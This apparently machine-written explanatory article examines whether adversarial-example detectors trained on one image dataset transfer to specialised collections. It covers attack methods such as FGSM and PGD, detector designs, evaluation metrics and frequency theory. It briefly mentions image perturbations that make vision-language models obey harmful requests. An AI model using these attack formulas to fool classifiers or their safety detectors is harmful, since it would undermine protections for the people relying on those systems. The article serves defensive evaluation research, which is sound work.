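# Whether adversarial-example detectors trained on one image dataset transfer to specialised image collections

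## Adversarial examples, detectors and what it means to transfer a detector

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, misclassifies it. An adversarial-example detector is a second program that labels each of the classifier's inputs clean or adversarial, so that the system can refuse a suspicious image or pass it to a person. Researchers build and test most detectors on a handful of general photograph collections, but many of the classifiers that need protection work on narrower kinds of images, such as faces, medical scans, road signs or satellite images. A detector trained on small pictures of cats and trucks may not work on photographs of the retina. Transfer matters in practice because training a new detector for every collection takes images and computing time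 that the owner of a small collection may not have.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

Let $x$ be an image that a classifier $f$ assigns to its correct class $y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call a second image $x'$ adversarial when

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon .$$

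Here $d$ is a distance between two images and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker may use. The definition needs this limit because an attacker who could change everything could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the classifier's new answer would be right. The usual distances are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) set $\epsilon$ to 8/255 for five of the seven attacks in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. On an ordinary 8-bit image, this lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255 in either direction.

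The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

$L$ is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. In the best-known example, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent, and the network's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

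Goodfellow and his co-authors explained this as the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose a single linear unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but the change in output grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. However, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues still considered the cause of the weakness an open research question in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

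Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a shorter stride $\alpha$. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the gradient taken at the current image,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The set $S$ contains the allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest allowed one whenever a step goes outside the limit. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point within the limit and may restart it several times. The basic iterative method, which is older, starts from the clean image.

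Three other attacks are common in tests of detectors. The C&W attack, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It looks for the smallest change that produces an error, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally stronger than FGSM but slower to compute. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a classifier err on most of the images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed such patterns under a maximum-norm limit in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), and the patterns changed the predicted class of about 78 to 94% of unseen test photographs, depending on the network. AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein's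 paper, is an ensemble of two self-tuning versions of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The tester has no settings to choose, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

### What a detector reads

Detectors use different kinds of information, and how much of a detector an engineer must rebuild when the images or the classifier change depends on which kind it uses.

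Some detectors examine only the image and don't use the protected classifier, so in principle they could work with any classifier. The detector in *FeatureLens* (2025) turns each image into 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and a small conventional classifier uses them to label the image clean or adversarial. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, describes an older variant by Kherchouche and colleagues. That detector evens out local brightness and contrast, fits a standard statistical curve to the resulting pixel values, and feeds the curve's parameters to a classifier, on the assumption that natural and manipulated images have different statistics. Krakover and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure how closely the image matches ten phrases such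 as "An image with high-frequency noise".

Other detectors use the classifier's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes between the image and the answer. One, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely the activations of a class's training images cluster around those of the new image, since adversarial images tend to have few training images nearby. Lee and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the activations of each class and score a new image by its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the distribution. Detectors of this kind are fitted to particular layers of one network, so replacing the network means fitting the detector again.

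Detectors can also work from the classifier's outputs alone. Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed, runs the classifier on the image and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and flags the image if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. The method can be used with any classifier, though the threshold may need resetting. Aigrain's detector is harder to transfer because it is a network that takes the logits, the classifier's raw scores for each class, as input. A network built for ten classes cannot accept the 200 scores of a larger classifier without new input weights.

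Detectors also differ in their training data. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its training used adversarial examples and unsupervised if it used only clean images. An unsupervised detector takes less work to refit on a new collection because no one has to generate adversarial examples first. Feature squeezing is unsupervised, and so is the CLIP-based detector, apart from some checking of its phrases against known attacks.

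### An early example: Metzen's detector network

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) published one of the early learned detectors in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, to 91.3% accuracy on clean test images. They then froze its weights and attached a small convolutional network to one of its middle layers. This network estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. They trained it on 45,000 images and an adversarial version of each. On a test set that was half clean and half adversarial, where guessing gives 50%, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack strong enough to push the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

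Metzen's group repeated the experiment on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with a different classifier and a newly trained detector. The detector's accuracy was at least 85%, except against the weakest setting of an $\ell_2$ iterative attack, where it did no better than chance. The training process seems to have caused this failure, because a detector trained on stronger versions of the same attack caught the weak version with 78% accuracy. The experiment shows that the training method works on larger images, but it doesn't test whether a trained detector transfers between datasets, because the group never ran the CIFAR-10 detector on ImageNet images or the ImageNet detector on CIFAR-10 images.

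They did test their detectors on other attacks, with uneven results. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate against FGSM and 61% against the $\ell_2$ version of DeepFool, which moves an image across the nearest class boundary. Detectors trained on small perturbations were much better at detecting large ones than detectors trained on large perturbations were at detecting small ones.

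Metzen's group found that an attacker with access to their detector's gradients could reduce its accuracy to near chance while also fooling the classifier. They then trained the detector against such an attacker, which kept its accuracy above 70% in their tests. Aldahdooh and colleagues still list this hardened version as circumventable, citing later experiments in which Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors with purpose-built loss functions. More recent designs, such as the CLIP-based one, need neither the classifier's activations nor adversarial images for training.

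### General benchmarks and specialised collections

Much of the work on detectors uses four general collections. Specialised collections, such as those in the last three rows of the table, vary widely in size.

| Collection | Image size in pixels | Contents | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 classes of animals and vehicles | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 classes of animals, plants and objects | 60,000 |
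| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 classes taken from ImageNet | 110,000 |
| ImageNet | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 classes | about 1.3 million |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 250 × 250 | faces of 5,749 people | about 13,000 |
| German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark | about 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 | 43 types of sign | about 52,000 |
| APTOS 2019 (retinal photographs) | often thousands across | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 3,662 |

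Resolution is the most visible difference. A CIFAR picture is a thumbnail, whereas a retinal photograph has millions of pixels and shows fine blood vessels. To use a detector built for thumbnails, an engineer has to shrink or crop the photograph. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which may blur the perturbation the detector should find.

Specialised collections are less varied than ImageNet. ImageNet includes dogs, teapots and mountain valleys against many different backgrounds, while pictures in a specialised collection share a subject and usually a layout, such as one face in the middle of the frame or one orange disc on black. Texture also differs. Road signs have flat areas of colour with hard edges, chest X-rays are grey and soft, and the grain of a scan depends on the machine that made it. A detector that relies on natural-image statistics has learned what ordinary photographs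 look like, and many scans look very different.

Labels are scarce where only a specialist can supply them, as with eye disease. The detector itself does not need disease labels, but the classifier it protects needs them for training, and anyone training a detector on adversarial examples needs that classifier to generate the examples.

Researchers' choice of test sets reflects convenience. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and two sets of digits, one handwritten and one cropped from house numbers. Krakover and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet and StreetSurfaceVis, a specialised set of road photographs in five surface classes. They chose StreetSurfaceVis partly because it appeared after CLIP, so CLIP could not have been trained on it.

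### What it means to transfer a detector

Transferring a detector means taking one trained on a source dataset and using it on a different target collection. The literature on adversarial examples also uses "transfer" in other senses. Wiyatno and colleagues define transferability as a property of attacks, meaning that an example made to fool one model can often fool another. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a universal perturbation computed on the network VGG-19 changed 54 to 74% of the predictions of five other networks. Such transfer helps an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier, but it does not show whether a detector would catch adversarial images in a new collection.

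Engineers also speak of transfer when they fine-tune a robust classifier. Mądry and colleagues train such a classifier, with weights $\theta$, by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

which means making the loss as small as possible under the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each training image. Someone may then continue the training on, say, chest X-rays in the hope that the resistance survives. The output is a diagnosis, and at no point does the system decide whether an input was adversarial.

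When a detector is transferred, the images, the classifier it protects and the attack may all change. If they change at once and the detector's score drops, we can't tell which change caused the drop. The attack is the easiest to isolate. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD examples and tests it without retraining on C&W, AutoAttack and two other attacks, using the same dataset. Attacking a second classifier on the same images similarly isolates the effect of the classifier. The choice of classifier matters even for detectors that never consult it, because it can change the perturbations. Krakover and colleagues ran FGSM on the same images against two networks and got visibly different perturbations.

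Changing only the images is harder. A CIFAR-10 network has ten classes, none of them for faces, so moving to a face collection normally requires a new classifier, whose gradients produce different perturbations even if the attack method and its $\epsilon$ stay the same. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for instance, built a separate classifier for each of their four datasets. The images can change alone only when one network handles both collections. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, can do this. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a defence for such models and separates a "cross-domain" test, which uses a new dataset, from a "cross-attack" test.

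### How much to adapt the detector

An engineer can use a detector trained on another dataset without changing its weights or threshold. This requires target images only to test whether the detector works.

Recalibration keeps the detector's weights and resets its threshold, usually using clean target images. The engineer runs these images through the detector and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would be flagged. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets that share at 2% of a clean development set. If the set holds 200 images, the threshold depends on the four or five highest scores, so it will be rough. Because recalibration doesn't change how the detector ranks images, it can reduce false alarms from a detector that gives every retinal photograph a high score, but it can't help one that gives clean and attacked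 photographs similar scores. For the CLIP-based detector, Krakover and colleagues use 200 clean target images both to set the threshold and to work out how to scale and weight the ten phrase similarities.

The next step up is to retrain the last layer. The engineer keeps the earlier layers, which extract features from the input, and fits only the final weights that turn those features into a decision. Full fine-tuning continues training every layer. Both methods ordinarily require adversarial target images as well as clean ones. A hospital doesn't have adversarial images on file, so someone has to make them by attacking the protected classifier or a stand-in for it, and has to guess which attack to prepare for. A last layer has few weights, so a small sample may be enough to fit it. Full fine-tuning can change more of the detector, but it can also overfit a small sample more easily. An engineer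 with plenty of target images can instead train a detector on them from the start, and that detector is the natural standard for judging transferred detectors.

In domain generalisation, the builder trains the detector on several different collections at once, with adversarial examples from each, so that it comes to rely on whatever signs of tampering they have in common. The detector should then work on an unseen collection without any target images. This approach needs a larger and more varied training set, and it assumes that the unseen collection resembles the training ones in the respects that matter for detection.

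## How a detector's generalisation is measured

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test whether detectors work beyond their training images, an experimenter trains one detector on each of several collections and tests every detector on all of them. The results fill a square table with a row for each training collection and a column for each test collection. The diagonal cells show results for training and test images from the same collection, and all other cells show transfer results. Each pair of collections needs testing in both directions because the results can differ. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) cites two older detectors that were about 80% accurate when trained on the MEDS face collection and tested on another, Multi-PIE, but only about 70% accurate in the opposite direction.

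Research on object recognition used this kind of table first. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) trained classifiers to find cars and people in six photograph datasets and tested each classifier on all six. Each classifier's training set had 500 images with the object and 2,000 without it. Here are some of the results for "person", given as average precision in percent, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Higher is better.

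| Trained on | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Caltech-101 | Tested on MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.7 | 76.7 | 61.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 22.5 | 99.6 | 65.8 |
| MSRC | 15.3 | 93.4 | 78.4 |

The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets, whose tests were easier on average. Torralba and Efros therefore calculated a "percent drop" of −63% for it, which looks like an improvement. On each of those five datasets, however, it scored below the classifier trained on that dataset. The gap averaged about 14 points and was 22.9 points on Caltech-101.

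### The transfer gap

To measure how well a detector transfers to a new dataset, its score there should be compared with that of a detector trained on that dataset. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets on which training and test data differ in realistic ways, gives the example of a program that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If the North American wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to separate, and even a program trained in North America would score lower there than the European program does in Europe. Comparing only the European program's two scores would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the change of continent between training and testing.

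For a detector, the fix is to put a target-trained detector beside each transfer result. Let $D_S$ be the detector trained on source dataset $S$, let $D_T$ be one trained on target collection $T$, and let $M(D, T)$ be a detector's score on a fixed set of test images from $T$. The transfer gap is

$$G_{S \to T} = M(D_T, T) - M(D_S, T).$$

Suppose a detector trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUC of 0.85 on retinal photographs. If a detector trained on retinal photographs reaches 0.87, the photographs are hard to screen and the transfer lowers the AUC by only 0.02. If it reaches 0.99, most of the difficulty comes from the transfer.

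The size of the target training set affects the measured gap, so $D_T$ should have as many training images as $D_S$ to isolate the effect of the shift. None of the datasets in *WILDS* had enough target data for this, so for several of them the benchmark uses a model trained on a mixture of source and target data. On satellite images, that model was 48.6% accurate in its worst region, against 32.3% for the model trained without target data. This comparison may understate the gap, because the model trained on the mixture has to fit both kinds of image.

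The owner of a small collection of, say, 500 images has a different question, namely whether a transferred detector beats one trained on those 500. A small or negative gap would be good news for her even if it only reflected the shortage of data. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a design that could answer both questions. It compares a detector moved without adaptation, an adapted one, and detectors trained from scratch on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100% of the target training data. The adapted detector had the higher AUC overall, but training from scratch remained competitive when data were scarcest. However, the experiment moves detectors between classifiers, and the source and target images always come from the same dataset.

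### The scores

A detector gives each image a score, and the system flags every image whose score reaches a threshold. This produces four counts: flagged adversarial images (true positives, TP), missed adversarial images (false negatives, FN), wrongly flagged clean images (false positives, FP) and clean images let through (true negatives, TN).

| Measure | Definition | Depends on the threshold? | Depends on the share of attacked images? |
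|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | yes | no |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | yes | no |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | yes | yes |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | yes | yes |
| AUC | chance that a random adversarial image outscores a random clean one, counting ties as half | no | no |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | recall at the threshold that flags, say, 1% of clean images | the chosen rate sets it | no |

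AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers print AUC as a percentage. AUC averages over thresholds nobody would use, including those that flag half of all clean images. Recall at a low false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs, and it can distinguish detectors whose AUCs are similar. In *ML-LOO* (2019), the new detector's AUC was only slightly higher than those of the detectors it was compared with, but its recall was much higher when few false positives were allowed.

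### When generalisation means a new attack

A paper can report excellent generalisation without testing a detector on a new image collection, and *FeatureLens* (December 2025) is an example. It uses 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 clean images for each of four attacks: FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images derived from ImageNet. It trains a detector on one attack, then tests it on each of the other three and on a mixture of all four, which makes 16 train-test pairs. With XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, it reports an average accuracy of 95.22% and an average AUC of 99.42% across the pairs. Four of the pairs are easier because the mixture includes the attack the detector was trained on.

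*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, April 2026) converts the protected classifier's activations into a graph of how information passed between layers, and trains a second network to label the graph clean or adversarial. All its images come from CIFAR-10. For a single classifier, the paper trains the detector on three white-box attacks, which can use the classifier's internals, and tests it on three black-box attacks, which cannot, then swaps the two groups. Accuracy ranged from 96.67% to 100%. The paper also studies two malware classifiers, but each has its own detector, so no detector in the paper is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

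Other recent papers follow the same pattern. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* trains and tests a separate detector for each of CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs. The lowest AUC on an unseen attack was 90.13%, which is a good result but doesn't measure whether the CIFAR-10 detector would work on STL-10. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) has one "generalization" test for new attacks and another for attacks on a different network. The practice goes back at least to *ML-LOO*, which used "transferability" to mean training on C&W and testing on other attacks.

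*MetaAdvDet* (2019) uses separate benchmarks for a change of dataset and a change of attacked network. In both, the detector trains on every type of attack. An engineer should check whether the dataset or the attacked network changed before relying on a claim of generalisation to choose a detector for X-rays.

A detector that scores well against fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their detector against such an attacker.

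### A high AUC with the wrong threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that applying a strictly increasing function to all of a model's scores leaves its AUC unchanged. A model can therefore have the same AUC on two datasets but need very different thresholds.

Suppose a detector scores clean source images between 0.1 and 0.4 and adversarial ones between 0.6 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Now suppose it is applied to retinal photographs, where fine blood vessels resemble noise and move every score halfway towards 1. Clean photographs then score between 0.55 and 0.70, and adversarial ones between 0.80 and 0.95. The AUC is still 1, but at the old threshold the detector flags every photograph. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would separate the two groups again.

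The results in *FeatureLens* include a milder real case. A small neural network trained on C&W images had an AUC of 99.19% on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 86.17%. The AUC alone proves that a better threshold existed. If recall never exceeds the false-positive rate by more than $J$, the area under the curve is at most $1-(1-J)^2/2$. The best accuracy on a balanced test set is $(1+J)/2$, so a detector with AUC $A$ must have some threshold with

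$$\text{accuracy} \geq 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2}} .$$

With an AUC of 99.19%, the best threshold gives an accuracy of at least 93.6% on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so the threshold used in the test lowered the detector's accuracy by more than 7 points. Only the attack had changed in that test, which suggests that most of the errors were missed attacks. A new image collection can also shift the detector's scores on clean images, and then the errors include false alarms.

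Text screening has the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which concerns programs that flag prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules, uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate when the harmless prompts change. A transfer study of image detectors needs to report the AUC, which shows whether recalibration could help, and the false-positive rate and recall at the old threshold, which show whether the detector works without recalibration.

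### Working out the false alarms

Many papers give recall and precision but leave out the false-positive rate. When the test set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the reader can recover it. Let there be $N$ of each, and write $R$ for recall, $P$ for precision and $F$ for the false-positive rate. The detector flags $RN$ adversarial images and $FN$ clean ones (here $FN$ is the product of $F$ and $N$), so

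$$P = \frac{RN}{RN + FN} = \frac{R}{R+F}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad F = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}.$$

If the test set has $c$ clean images for each adversarial one, the right-hand side must be divided by $c$.

Results from Ben Hmida and colleagues support the formula. Their detector, trained and tested on FGSM attacks, had 97.50% recall and 96.06% precision. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of 4.0%, or 8 of the 200 clean test images, so the detector would have classified 96% of clean images correctly. Averaging that with the 97.5% recall gives 96.75%, which is exactly the accuracy they report.

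The formula can reveal a worrying false-positive rate behind respectable-looking results. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports that its new detector had 87% accuracy, 93% recall and 83% precision in one of the tests on a different network. These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged 19% of clean images.

Attacked images are likely to be far rarer in real use than in these tests. If a system receives 10,000 images a day and 10 of them are attacked, a detector with 99% recall catches about 10 attacks a day. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also raises about 200 false alarms on the 9,990 clean images. If moving to a new collection raises that rate to 40% and recall stays the same, the detector raises about 4,000 false alarms a day while still catching about 10 attacks.

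On a balanced test set, the first detector would have a precision of 98% and the second 71%. On the daily stream, their precisions are 4.7% and 0.25%. Someone checking every flagged image would review about 21 images for each attack found with the first detector, and about 400 with the second. For true and false alarms to be equally common, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Accuracy is not a useful measure on such a stream, because a program that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

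### Choices that change the result

A detector's threshold can be set using clean images from the source dataset, from a separate sample of the target collection, or from the test set itself. Only a threshold set on source images tests the detector unchanged. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate usually involves an unstated recalibration, because the experimenter finds the 1% point using the clean test images. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) draws 200 clean target images before moving its detector to a new dataset, so its transfer scores include some help from the target collection.

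A detector's measured recall also depends on whether the test set includes failed attacks, which are altered images that do not fool the classifier. By the usual definition these are not adversarial examples, but an experimenter may leave them in. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 images and 600 of them fool the classifier. If the detector flags 570 of those 600 and 200 of the 400 failures, its recall is 95% on the successful attacks and 77% on all the altered images. Attacks succeed more often on some datasets than on others, so counting failures can make recall differ between two datasets even if the detector catches successful attacks equally well on both.

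Larger perturbations are generally easier to detect. *FeatureLens* tested attacks that alter an image to make a vision-language model obey a harmful request, and accuracy rose from 86.82% at a limit of 16/255 to 98.20% with no limit. A fair cross-dataset test therefore keeps perturbation size constant, which experimenters do not always do. The PGD attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* had a limit of 0.04 and 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but 0.03 and 10 steps on STL-10. This difference does not matter when each dataset has its own detectors, but it would confound a comparison between datasets. Ben Hmida and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255, as a stress test.

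Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the perturbation limit at 8/255 on all three of their datasets and corrected for differences in how the images had been rescaled. The same limit still allows a larger total perturbation in a larger image. If every colour value changes by 8/255, the Euclidean size of the perturbation is 1.7 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224-by-224 one. A detector that adds up evidence over the whole image therefore has much more evidence to use in the larger one.

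Resizing can remove the difference in image size between datasets but introduce another difference. Vashagh and Razavi-Far shrank the STL-10 photographs to the size of CIFAR pictures, so their STL-10 results cannot show how the detector handles larger images. It also matters whether images are resized before or after the attack, because shrinking an image can blur the perturbation only if it has already been added.

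A detector can score well by recognising differences in file compression rather than the attack. This can happen if the clean images are JPEGs, which lose fine detail in compression, and the experimenter saves the attacked images without compression. Image collections also differ in ways a classifier can recognise. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a photograph came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The experimenter should therefore draw clean and attacked images from the same collection and load, resize and save both in the same way.

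The last choice is the number of test images. With 8 false alarms among 200 clean images, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The cross-attack results in *NeuroTrace* seem to come from even fewer images. The recalls and false-positive rates are all multiples of 1/30, such as 93.33% and 3.33%, which fits a test set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 30 clean images, its true false-positive rate could be almost 10%.

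Specialised collections make this problem worse. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below the 0.1% needed in the example above, an experimenter needs to test about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms. The APTOS retinal collection has 3,662 images, which would barely suffice even if none were used to train the classifier.

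## Theoretical reasons why a detector should or should not transfer

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, and the detector has to detect $\delta$ without access to the original image. There is a good argument that a detector that can do this on one collection can do it on another, but there are also good arguments that it can't, because both $x$ and $\delta$ change with the collection.

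### The case for transfer

Many detectors begin with a linear transform $T$ of the image, such as a filter or a Fourier transform. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns that vary slowly across it (low frequencies) and patterns that vary quickly (high frequencies). Because $T$ is linear,

$$T(x+\delta) = T(x) + T(\delta),$$

so a given perturbation contributes the same $T(\delta)$ to any image.

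Suppose $T$ takes the differences between neighbouring pixels, and an attack changes four pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8 and −8. In a patch of plain sky where all four pixels are 200, the differences go from 0, 0, 0 to −16, 16, −16. In a patch of hair with pixels 40, 180, 60 and 170, they go from 140, −120, 110 to 124, −104, 94. The attack adds −16, 16, −16 in both cases. If perturbations in general have a recognisable $T(\delta)$, a detector could learn it from one collection and find it in another.

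*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, by Chao Wang and colleagues, states what else has to hold. $T(x)$ must follow one consistent statistical pattern for all clean images, and $T(\delta)$ must follow a clearly different one for all the attacks of interest. Wang's group supports this with two conjectures:

- **Frequency.** Natural images are smooth in most places and repeat themselves, so low frequencies dominate and the energy falls off with frequency according to a power law. Attack algorithms usually contain no term that controls the frequencies of the perturbation, so its energy very likely doesn't follow that law.
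- **Position.** In a natural image, each frequency component has a non-random layout. The perturbation very likely lacks this layout, again because nothing in the attack controls it. Rapid variation in the middle of a smooth region is therefore suspicious.

Wang and colleagues say researchers widely accept these conjectures but have not rigorously proved them. Wang and colleagues also limit the conjectures to perturbations that look like noise. An attack that recolours an object would leave no noise-like trace, while harmless noise or file compression could trigger a false alarm.

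Recent measurements give the frequency conjecture some support. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP concentrated on middle and high frequencies because small changes there do the most damage. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a perturbation limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025), a paper on detecting forged images, found that FGSM and other manipulations of computer-generated faces generally differed most from real photographs at high frequencies. However, each manipulation had its own pattern, so a detector trained on only one of them may miss the others.

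### The perturbation depends on the dataset and the classifier

FGSM and PGD compute perturbations from the protected classifier's gradient, so the perturbations usually change with the image collection, and the new ones may lack the patterns the detector learned to recognise.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies of a PGD perturbation most affected the classifier's output. These were high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers but low to middle frequencies for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet classifiers, and the pattern held for other network designs, image sizes and $\ell_2$ attacks. They also trained classifiers on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet, so the ImageNet classifier relied much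 more on coarse structure. A detector that learned to use high-frequency traces on CIFAR-10 might therefore use the wrong frequencies on ImageNet. All three datasets contain general photographs, so the results don't show which frequencies would matter most in perturbations of retinal photographs or X-rays.

The classifier can affect whether a detector transfers, even when the dataset stays the same. When Maiya and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attacks, the important frequencies moved towards the low end. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) likewise found that PGD perturbations against such a classifier lay mainly in the low frequencies. So a hospital that trained its classifier to resist attacks could make its detector less effective, even if its images stayed the same.

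An attacker can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to low or to high frequencies when attacking vision-language models, and both versions worked well at a perturbation limit of 8/255. This is consistent with the CLIP result, because an inefficient low-frequency attack can still succeed if the limit is large enough. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the image through a generative network instead of pixel by pixel. On 100 images, its perturbations had most of their energy at very low frequencies, as natural images do.

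Universal perturbations should be the easiest case for transfer, because the same $\delta$ is added to every image. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites a finding that high frequencies dominate successful universal perturbations. Wang's group used universal perturbations in its cross-dataset tests, so good results in those tests may not carry over to PGD, which computes a separate $\delta$ for each image.

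### The image as interference

The additive argument has another weakness, which the patch of hair illustrates. The attack's contribution of 16 stands out against differences of zero but not against differences of 140. Wang's group describes detection as a test for the presence of $\delta$ under "strong interference from image content". Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of the transformed values, with weights $w$. Then

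$$s(x+\delta) = w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\delta).$$

The first term is the score of the clean image, which varies from image to image. The detector works if the second term is large compared with this variation. Training chooses weights that achieve this on the source dataset, but the clean scores on another collection may have a different average, a wider spread or both. Some detectors use the energy of each value, which is its square. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, $2\,T(x)\,T(\delta)$, so the trace also depends on the image.

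Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, has dealt with this problem for years, because a hidden message, like an adversarial perturbation, is a faint pattern added to an unknown picture. Researchers in that field call the problem cover-source mismatch when a detector is used on clean images unlike those in its training set. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) lists the causes as the sensor, the device settings, the subject, later processing and compression. According to *Steganalysis into the Wild*, the processing of the raw image matters more than the sensor or the shooting conditions. If adversarial perturbations behave the same way, two clinics with identical cameras but different export software could need different detectors. The same paper also separates mismatch between two sources from the intrinsic difficulty of one source, much as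 the transfer gap separates the effect of moving a detector from the difficulty of the target collection.

### A bound on the target error

Learning theory offers a general statement about models that move between datasets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda .$$

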